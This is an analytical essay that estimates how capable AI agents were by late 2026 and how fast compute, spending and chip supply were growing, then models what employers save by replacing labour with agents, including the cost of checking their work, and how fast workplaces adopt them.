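When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose about 7.5-fold in roughly eight months. Another rise of the same size would take the success rate to about 59% in early 2027, though two data points are a weak basis for a trend.

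Even 16.1% is far below what we would expect from METR's horizons. An agent with a 16-hour horizon, the longest METR said in May that it could measure reliably, should complete a typical 11.5-hour task more than half the time. One likely reason for the gap is that many of the projects involve drawings, three-dimensional models, sound or video, and agents that are weak at seeing what is on a screen will struggle to judge whether a building plan looks right. The standard is also stricter, since an animation has to be as good as one somebody paid for, while METR counts a program as a success if it passes every test.

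Agents look much closer to professionals on OpenAI's own test, GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) drew tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, using the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In blind comparisons on 220 tasks in September 2025, experts rated the output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In updated results, the top model scored roughly 74%.

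In the autumn of 2025, the best agents matched professionals on almost half the tasks in GDPval and about one in forty in the Remote Labor Index. The difference comes largely from the kinds of work tested. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing a document or similar piece of work from material the model already has, which is close to what language models do best. The Remote Labor Index tests whole projects, often in formats that models handle badly. GDPval is probably more relevant to a secretary or analyst, and the Remote Labor Index to an architect.

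GDPval's score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. If a model wins or ties 74% of comparisons, the 26% it loses could involve anything from slightly clumsy wording to an error that makes the client lose a lawsuit. Employers usually know roughly what mistakes to expect from a human professional. With an agent, someone may have to read every document to find the harmful errors, which could cancel out much of the time the agent saved.

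### From tasks to whole jobs

None of these tests has an agent do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not mean agents could automate digital professions from start to finish. In the tests, someone has already chosen each task, gathered the relevant files and decided what a good result is, while in a real job an employee does much of that without being asked.

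OpenAI's research organisation is a likely place for an early exception, because its staff know the models unusually well and have large budgets for using them. In September the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own description, it works under human direction, so it is still a task-level agent. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

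That division of labour could change. The Rundown AI reports that in the November interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

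The evidence is fairly strong that job-level agents did not yet exist for most office and research work in late 2026. Without human help, agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them, and even the best agent failed about five in six freelance projects. A narrow job that is mostly watching for known problems might be an exception, given the 79% success rate on monitoring, but an employer would still need a way to catch the 21% that fail.

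Agents can be very valuable without reaching that level. OpenAI asked 101 people to imagine losing their frontier agents for three months, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. The question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they actually had to lose colleagues. Still, the answer suggests that a team may value an agent more than several of its members, even if the agent can't replace any one of them.

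## The compute and money going into AI

Much of the confidence that agents will keep improving rests on the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. AI's abilities have risen along with effective compute, which is still growing fast, so abilities should keep rising. The argument is appealing because companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them, which makes compute easier to predict than research breakthroughs. But it only works if abilities keep rising with effective compute and somebody keeps paying for more of it.

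One sign of the relationship is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist published OpenAI's. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that makes a model a good agent, so it supports only part of the argument.

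### A year's growth in effective compute

The definition is an identity:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. If a developer uses five times as much compute, and better algorithms need only a sixth as much compute for the same result, effective compute grows 30-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The chips sold in a quarter, the chips already installed and the compute used in one training run all grow at different rates. The table takes Epoch AI's growth estimates for these three measures and for OpenAI's compute supply, and multiplies each by six to account for algorithmic efficiency.

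| What is growing | Compute, per year | With sixfold better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 15× |
| All AI chips installed worldwide, in 2025 | About 3× | About 18× |
| OpenAI's computing power, in 2024 and 2025 | About 4× | About 24× |
| One leading language model's training run, since 2020 | About 5× | About 30× |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis of chip sales, and the next two come from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI gives a range of four to six for the last figure.

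The size of the training run matters most for how capable the next model is. The installed stock of chips determines how many copies people can run and how many experiments researchers can try. Chip sales indicate how fast the stock can grow in later years, since it can't outgrow sales for long. The stock tripled in 2025 because sales had surged about sixfold in 2023, which left each later year's sales large compared with the chips already in place. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate. Training runs can then grow faster than the stock only by using a larger share of the world's chips or running for longer.

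### How much of the progress came from algorithms

The compute used in the largest training runs may already be growing more slowly than its past trend. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, the most of any run known at the time. By December 2026, the highest estimate in its database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, according to Our World in Data. The record rose 1.9-fold in 14 months, while the trend of fivefold growth a year would have raised it about 6.5-fold. This evidence is patchy because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest models.

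Developers' own statements are consistent with this. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that this total included reinforcement learning. A reply to that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

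The identity gives a rough check on Kaplan's claim. On the long-run trend, with yearly gains of sixfold from algorithms and fivefold from compute, algorithms supplied about 53% of the growth, measured in doublings. If compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, the share from algorithms was about 77%.

This weakens one objection to the input argument, that progress will stop when training runs can't get any bigger. METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in late 2026. Suppose they rise with effective compute according to a power law:

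horizon growth = (growth in effective compute)^*a*

With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, *a* is about 0.68. If training runs stopped growing but algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, horizons would grow about 3.4-fold a year and double every 6.8 months, close to METR's original seven-month rate. If effective compute had been growing only tenfold a year, *a* would be about 1, and horizons would still double about every 4.7 months after training runs stopped growing.

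These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the two factors aren't independent. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many improvements also have a substantial effect only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. If developers stopped making training runs larger, they would miss the extra efficiency that such improvements bring at larger scales.

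### Chips, data centres and room for agents

Epoch AI counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI work in 2023. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, though some were not yet installed. About 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The largest sites are growing at a similar speed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity is therefore growing about 3.3-fold a year and power capacity about 2.3-fold, so each watt at the largest sites delivers roughly 40% more computing every year. The biggest site in late 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Huawei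 data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. To write each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of everything in the context window. When the context is long, moving this data takes more time than the calculations do. Agents have long contexts because they accumulate files, commands and error messages as they work, so they benefit especially from newer chips with faster and larger memory.

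Chips generate text much more slowly when contexts are long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by late 2025 could run one large open model. Together they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. A chip can therefore serve far fewer agents, which need long contexts, than chatbot users. Even so, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

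### Who is paying

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would probably spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so $700 billion would pay for at most 18. The actual number would be lower because some of the money goes on leases, power contracts and existing systems.

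Until recently the cloud companies could cover these bills from their ordinary business. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or run down savings.

Much of the growth in demand comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, up from about $9 billion when the year began. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) cites a securities filing that put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, 12 times the figure a year earlier. Growth over the previous quarter had slowed from about 144% to 47%, a rate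 that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

The same filing showed an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, or almost 60% of its revenue. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million.

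Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its initial public offering in November was the largest on record at about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering equaled about two years of compute spending at the third-quarter rate, or 9% of the commitments. Anthropic can therefore meet the commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly, investors provide much more money, or suppliers agree to change the terms. These bills give the company a strong reason to keep selling more capable products.

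OpenAI has also committed to spending ahead of its revenue. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue had passed an annual rate of $25 billion in February. The data centres it uses could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, and it internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

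### What could slow the growth

Chip supply was already a constraint in 2026. The computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, well below the sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Supply can still jump, as it did when Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in a single quarter of 2026.

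The leading developers have been able to add compute faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's total triples, they reach 80% in just under five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, they reach 80% in three years, around the end of 2028. After that, their growth has to slow to roughly the industry's rate unless the industry speeds up.

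Epoch AI calculates that speeding up the industry enough to maintain fourfold growth at that point would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, even with better chips. Just doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

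The stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If the stock has just tripled in a year, two-thirds of it was added in that year. If sales of computing power then stayed flat, the stock would still grow by 67% in the next year and 40% in the year after. The input argument is therefore much safer for 2027 than for 2030, but even the later slowdown would be gradual.

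It is harder to predict when **power** will become a constraint. The ten-month doubling of the largest site's capacity shows that developers were still finding enough electricity for individual projects in 2026. Local opposition is a more visible problem. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). A rejected project can often move elsewhere, so the most likely effects are delay and higher costs. Statewide restrictions would matter much more, because most of the world's AI chips are in the US.

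The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, ahead of compute. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment. Epoch AI instead thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because Anthropic's suppliers and landlords have raised nearly $50 billion of debt.

The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for computing systems built around Google's chips. A specially created company borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they get 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five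 data centres, and Google has promised partial support if the company that rents them defaults.

Epoch AI is right that lenders supplied a great deal of money to a young company, much of it before its revenue took off in 2026. But only 13% of the money for the computing systems was lent without Broadcom's protection, so the deals are clearer evidence of investors' trust in Broadcom and Google than of their trust in Anthropic. This arrangement can grow only as far as a few large suppliers are willing to guarantee their customers' debts. Epoch AI's warning about $1 trillion of annual spending implies that this limit could be reached later in the decade.

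### Whether it is a bubble

Those guarantees are also part of the case that AI investment is a bubble. Broadcom profits when Anthropic leases more chips, but if Anthropic fails, Broadcom loses both sales and money on the guarantee. The cloud companies are spending more than their operations bring in, and they depend heavily on two customers whose spending commitments far exceed their revenue. The lenders' collateral is computing equipment that loses value as better chips arrive. The St. Louis Fed estimated that AI investment supplied almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, a larger contribution than IT investment made at the height of the dot-com boom.

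Competition also makes the revenue less secure. The price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that stops improving its models could therefore lose much of its pricing power within a year, even though its leases last five years.

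The main reply to worries about overbuilding is that customers already want more computing power than the industry can supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year at a fixed price and model size, while supply grows 3.4-fold. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be unlikely if data centres were standing empty. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than its lenders could have assumed when they made many of their loans.

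The token estimates are too wide to show when demand passes supply. In Epoch AI's model, demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and supply was between 500 million and 20 billion. At those growth rates, demand could already have passed supply or could take more than four years to do so. Some of the demand also depends on prices that may not last. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that a subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month often uses more compute than $20 can buy.

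Rising chip rental prices and revenue are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that the industry had already built far too much in 2026. They don't show that Anthropic can grow enough to meet $895 billion of commitments. Investors in the telecoms boom of the 1990s were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many still lost their money because the industry built too much too early. A crash in AI could likewise bankrupt companies and slow new building while leaving millions of working chips for others to use.

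### What investment is evidence for

Investment is good evidence that the inputs to AI will keep growing for a year or two. Companies have ordered the equipment, builders have started work, and lenders release money as the systems arrive. About $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's systems should reach the equipment company by summer 2027. A crisis could interrupt this growth, but the forecast doesn't depend on what anyone thinks AI will eventually do.

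The compute and money going into AI are only limited evidence that investors expect it to replace labour. Leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest had other uses, such as choosing posts and adverts on social media, which took about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Lenders to Anthropic's suppliers can also be repaid without agents that can do whole jobs, as long as the lease payments continue for five years or Broadcom stays solvent.

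Anthropic's shareholders are betting on much more. A 5% annual return on the company's $1.75 trillion valuation would take about $88 billion a year in profit. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year, and at a 30% profit margin it would have to reach about $290 billion. Selling AI that replaces staff could bring in that much, but so could selling very good tools to people who keep their jobs, so we can't infer from the share price which of the two investors expect.

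Investment also doesn't show that anyone can build job-level or expert-surpassing agents. Investors have some relevant information, since they see sales figures and can question the people who train the models. But most of them learn about the technology from the same tests and demonstrations as everyone else, so treating their money as separate evidence would largely count those results twice. The money does fund the attempt to build such agents. Of Carlsmith's two premises, it directly supports Incentives, because companies are already spending heavily on systems that act. It supports Possibility only through the extra compute and research it buys, and the input argument was meant to establish how far these will advance agents.

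## What an employer could gain by replacing labour with agents

Labour is the largest cost in most economies, so an agent that did even a small part of people's work more cheaply could save employers a great deal. AI companies could charge for some of that saving. Anthropic's valuation may depend on sales of about $290 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of what the world's workers earn. Whether an agent saves money on a particular task often depends less on its price than on how often it succeeds and how long someone needs to check its work.

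### The size of the wage bill

American employers were spending $16.35 trillion a year on their staff, at the rate for the second quarter of 2026, including benefits and contributions to pensions and social insurance, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026). Wages and salaries alone came to $13.45 trillion, according to its *Compensation of Employees* (2026), so every dollar of wages cost employers about $1.22.

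The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* puts labour's share of world output at 52.6% in 2025, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts total world output at $118.2 trillion. Together, these figures imply labour income of roughly $62 trillion. Employers' payroll is smaller, because the measure also counts the labour income of self-employed people, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains.

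Labour's share of US income has been falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, was 52.8% in the second quarter, its lowest ever, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The decline began long before AI agents were available, so it isn't evidence on its own that AI is replacing workers.

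Agents that only operate computers could never save employers the whole wage bill, since much of it pays for physical work such as nursing and building. But saving just 1% of US labour costs would be worth about $163 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2026.

### Why an agent could cost less than a person

Chan and colleagues expected companies whose systems were more agentic to make more profit than their competitors, partly because such systems need less human help and people's time is expensive. They also thought an agent might find better ways to do the work, because it isn't told how to proceed and can search a wider range of solutions. Their example was move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked confusing but helped it win. That example doesn't transfer easily to office work, because Go has a definite winner and players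 soon learn whether an unusual move was good, whereas a company may need a year to judge an unusual marketing plan.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society through many ordinary decisions to replace human work, without any sudden takeover by AI. They attribute much of the appeal for companies to how easily software scales. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. Once a developer has trained a model, a company can run another copy for the cost of the computing power. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while an agent doesn't get tired and could work all 8,760. A company could also run 500 agents for one busy week and none the next, which would be very hard to do with staff.

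Kulveit and colleagues add that employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. They expect competition to push companies towards AI so strongly that firms insisting on strict human oversight might not survive. They also expect firms to stop training people for work they think AI will soon do. This would leave fewer skilled people and increase the need for automation, even if the AI arrived later than planned.

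These gains assume that the agent can do the work, and the employer must still pay to run each copy. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, but employers often move to newer models that use more computing power on each task, so their bills may fall much more slowly.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an employer gives a task to an agent, has someone check the result, and starts again if it is wrong. Each attempt costs *a* for the agent and *c* for the checking, and succeeds with probability *p*. The employer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

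expected cost = (*a* + *c*) / *p*

The agent saves money if this is less than *W*, the cost of paying a person to do the task, which is the case when its success rate is higher than (*a* + *c*) / *W*.

If a task takes a worker four hours at $75 an hour, it costs the employer $300. An agent might cost $20 per attempt and succeed half the time. If checking each attempt takes half an hour at the same wage, an attempt costs $57.50 and the finished task costs $115 on average, a saving of 62%. If checking takes three hours, an attempt costs $245 and the finished task costs $490 on average, so the employer would do better to leave the task with the worker. The table gives the expected cost at other success rates.

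| Time to check one attempt | 25% success | 50% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $130 | $65 | $36 |
| 30 minutes | $230 | $115 | $64 |
| 1 hour | $380 | $190 | $106 |
| 3 hours | $980 | $490 | $272 |

Cheaper agents don't help much when checking is slow. Cutting the price of an attempt from $20 to $2 would lower the $115 cost to $79, but the $490 cost would fall only to $454. Even a free agent saves money only if checking takes less than *p* times the length of the task, a limit of two hours in this example.

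This is consistent with the observation by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, that early AI products spread fastest in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the output in seconds. Chan and colleagues considered the objection that frequent failures would put companies off more agentic systems, and replied that hype and investment would probably outweigh the failures. Companies may tolerate failures even without hype, because an agent that fails half the time can still more than halve the cost of a task if its failures are easy to spot.

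The rule is too generous to agents in one respect, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which wasn't true of GPT-5 on METR's tasks. If an agent can always do half of an employer's tasks and can never do the other half, retrying is a waste of money. The employer should try once and give the failures to a person:

expected cost = *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

With half an hour of checking this comes to $207.50, so the saving drops from 62% to 31%.

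The rule also leaves out the cost of connecting the agent to the company's systems and writing instructions for it, which is worth paying only if the task comes up often. When an agent takes over an employee's four-hour task, the company still pays that employee's salary, so it gains only if it gives the employee other useful work or ends up employing fewer people.

### Errors that nobody catches

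The most important omission is bad work that gets past the check. Suppose the checker misses a share *m* of the agent's failures, and each missed failure does *D* dollars of damage. The expected cost becomes

[*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *D*] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*]

In the half-hour example, suppose the checker misses one failure in ten. The combined cost of the agent and checking falls from $115 to $105, but 9% of the results the employer accepts are wrong. The agent is then cheaper than the person only if a missed error does less than $2,150 of damage. If the checker misses half of the failures, the combined cost falls to $77, but a third of the accepted results are wrong, and the agent is cheaper only if a missed error does less than $670 of damage. Careless checking therefore makes an agent look cheaper, because the employer accepts bad work instead of paying for another attempt.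 People make mistakes too, so *D* should cover only the damage beyond what a person's mistakes would have caused.

Catalini and colleagues built a model of the whole economy around this problem. They treat checking as the scarce resource, and in their model its cost for a given task is

checking cost = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

A programmer learns about a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how things will turn out without waiting, although experts also charge more. Employers have a limited budget for checking, which depends on what the task is worth to them. Comparing the cost of the agent with the wage, and the cost of checking with this budget, gives four kinds of work:

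| | Agent costs less than a person | Agent costs more than a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking is affordable** | Safe industrial zone | Human artisan zone |
| **Checking is unaffordable** | Runaway risk zone | Pure tacit zone |

Under the break-even rule, an employer facing three hours of checking should keep the person. Catalini and colleagues expect many employers to skip the check instead, which puts the task in the runaway risk zone. Suppose an unchecked attempt costs $20, half of the results are wrong, and each wrong result does $1,000 of damage. If $600 of that damage falls on customers or other outsiders, the employer's average cost is $220, less than the $300 it would pay a person. Including the damage to outsiders, the average cost is $520. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for such damage, which would remove the saving.

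They also argue that automation could make checking more expensive over time. People learn to judge work by doing it, and junior staff get much of their practice from the routine tasks that agents are likely to take first. In the simplest version of their model, experience in the long run is proportional to the time people spend practising. If practice halves, checking eventually takes twice as long. At the same wages, half an hour of checking would become an hour, and the $115 task would cost $190. Companies could prevent this by paying people to practise on simulated work, but they might then lose the newly trained experts to competitors.

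The argument depends on computing power making agents cheaper without also making it cheaper to check their work. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker is likely to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. That is a real danger, but human checkers are not very reliable. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, its automatic check stopped far more of them than people did, although spotting a destructive command is much easier than judging whether a market analysis is sound. Catalini and colleagues also count any check that becomes fully measurable, such as an automatic test of a program, as ordinary work that agents can do. The checking left for people is therefore scarce partly by definition, and the important question is how much of it remains as AI improves.

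### How large the total gains could be

Economists' estimates of the total gains differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI will do. One of the lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated the rise in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For small changes, this is roughly

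productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy and that companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%, the average from experiments in which people used AI to help with writing and customer support. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each affected task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

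The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on experiments in which early chatbots assisted people. If companies used AI for all of the exposed tasks and saved 62% of labour costs, as in the half-hour example, the same formula would give about 6.5%, ten times as much. That would still be a one-off gain spread over years.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the economy invests part of its output in more chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. Acemoglu assumed that AI would do a small, fixed share of tasks, but in GATE that share can keep rising until AI does all of them.

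Replacing labour has such a large effect in models of this kind because the supply of workers normally limits growth. A standard way to describe an economy is

output = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 32%, because each worker gets less and less out of extra equipment. Doubling both doubles output. If agents can stand in for workers, companies can in effect manufacture labour, and then use the extra output to make more of it.

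Tasks that AI can't do would hold this back. Suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over 90% of them at almost no cost. People can then spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so output can rise at most tenfold. Over 20 years, a tenfold rise is 12% growth a year. If AI takes over only half of the tasks, output can at most double, which is 3.5% a year over the same period. Growth like GATE's therefore requires AI to do nearly everything, including much physical work, whereas Acemoglu's estimate requires very little of it.

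A company can save 62% on a task even if the whole economy gains less than 1% in a decade. Low estimates of the economy-wide gain are therefore weak evidence against Carlsmith's premise that the incentives are strong, though they are better evidence against the idea that agents will soon transform the economy.

### Assistance or autonomy

People who use AI as an assistant also finish work faster, so some of the savings don't require an agent. At $75 an hour, a person who does the four-hour task 2.6 times as fast costs $115, the same as the agent with half an hour of checking. The threefold speedup that people reported in METR's survey would reduce the cost to $100. The 18% time saving that METR measured for returning programmers would reduce it only to $246.

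The agent's advantage grows as it becomes more reliable. If it succeeds 90% of the time and checking takes ten minutes, the agent costs $36, and a person with an assistant would have to work more than eight times as fast to match it. Someone who still has to follow every step is unlikely to work that fast.

But the agent in the half-hour example still needs people too. The employer pays for two checks on average, so the task takes one hour of human time instead of four. If all of a ten-person team's work were like this, two or three people could handle it, even though no agent could do any one person's whole job. Agents that only do individual tasks can therefore provide most of the saving. Eliminating the remaining hour of checking would save another $75, a quarter of the original cost. That $75 is 65% of the task's cost with an agent, though, so employers are more tempted to cut back on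 checking once delegation is routine.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks that companies already lean too far towards replacing people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that AI which extends what people can do ultimately creates far more value than AI which imitates them, because it makes new products and services possible. Workers whom a machine can replace also lose bargaining power, so some of what employers could gain from agents would come from lower pay rather than higher output. Suppose an employer uses the threat of a $115 agent to cut the pay for a task from $300 to $200, and never runs the agent. The employer gains the $100 that the worker loses, and the economy produces the same amount as before.

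Acemoglu argues that the tax system also biases employers towards automation. With Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that US taxes took more than 25% of the return on labour but only about 5% of the return on software and equipment. Suppose an employer pays $100 for a task, of which $25 goes in tax and $75 to the worker. An untaxed agent that costs $90 saves the employer $10, but it uses $90 of resources to replace work that someone would have done for $75. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is good enough to displace workers but barely more productive than they are. If they are right, employers could have a strong incentive to use agents that do little for the economy as a whole.

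*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automating work and augmenting people is vague, has had little empirical testing and fits economic history badly. The usual example of augmentation is Amazon, which Jeff Bezos built as a new kind of bookshop instead of putting robots in the old kind. Amazon gave customers a far wider choice, but it also took business from existing shops and their workers. The half-hour example is ambiguous in the same way, because the person doing the checks could be an employee with a powerful new tool or the only one left from a team of four.

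Which description fits depends largely on demand. A company won't commission research that is worth $200 to it if the research costs $300, but it will if the cost falls to $115. A lower cost can therefore lead a company to commission more tasks, even as each task needs fewer people. In the half-hour example, the company would have to commission four times as many tasks to keep the same number of people busy.

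## How fast workplaces are adopting agents

An employer can't collect these savings just by buying an agent. Someone has to find out which tasks it does well, connect it to the company's systems and decide who answers for its mistakes. New technologies have often taken decades to spread through workplaces for reasons like these. In April 2025 Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would follow the same pattern. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

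### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor split the process into four stages. The programming examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What changes | Example from programming | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Language models | Research, and lessons from real use |
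| Products | Developers make something people can use | AI code editor | Making it reliable enough |
| Adoption | Individuals learn to use it | People creating simple apps with AI | Habits and learning curves |
| Reorganisation | Companies, professions and laws adapt | Software tailored to each user | Getting many people to agree |

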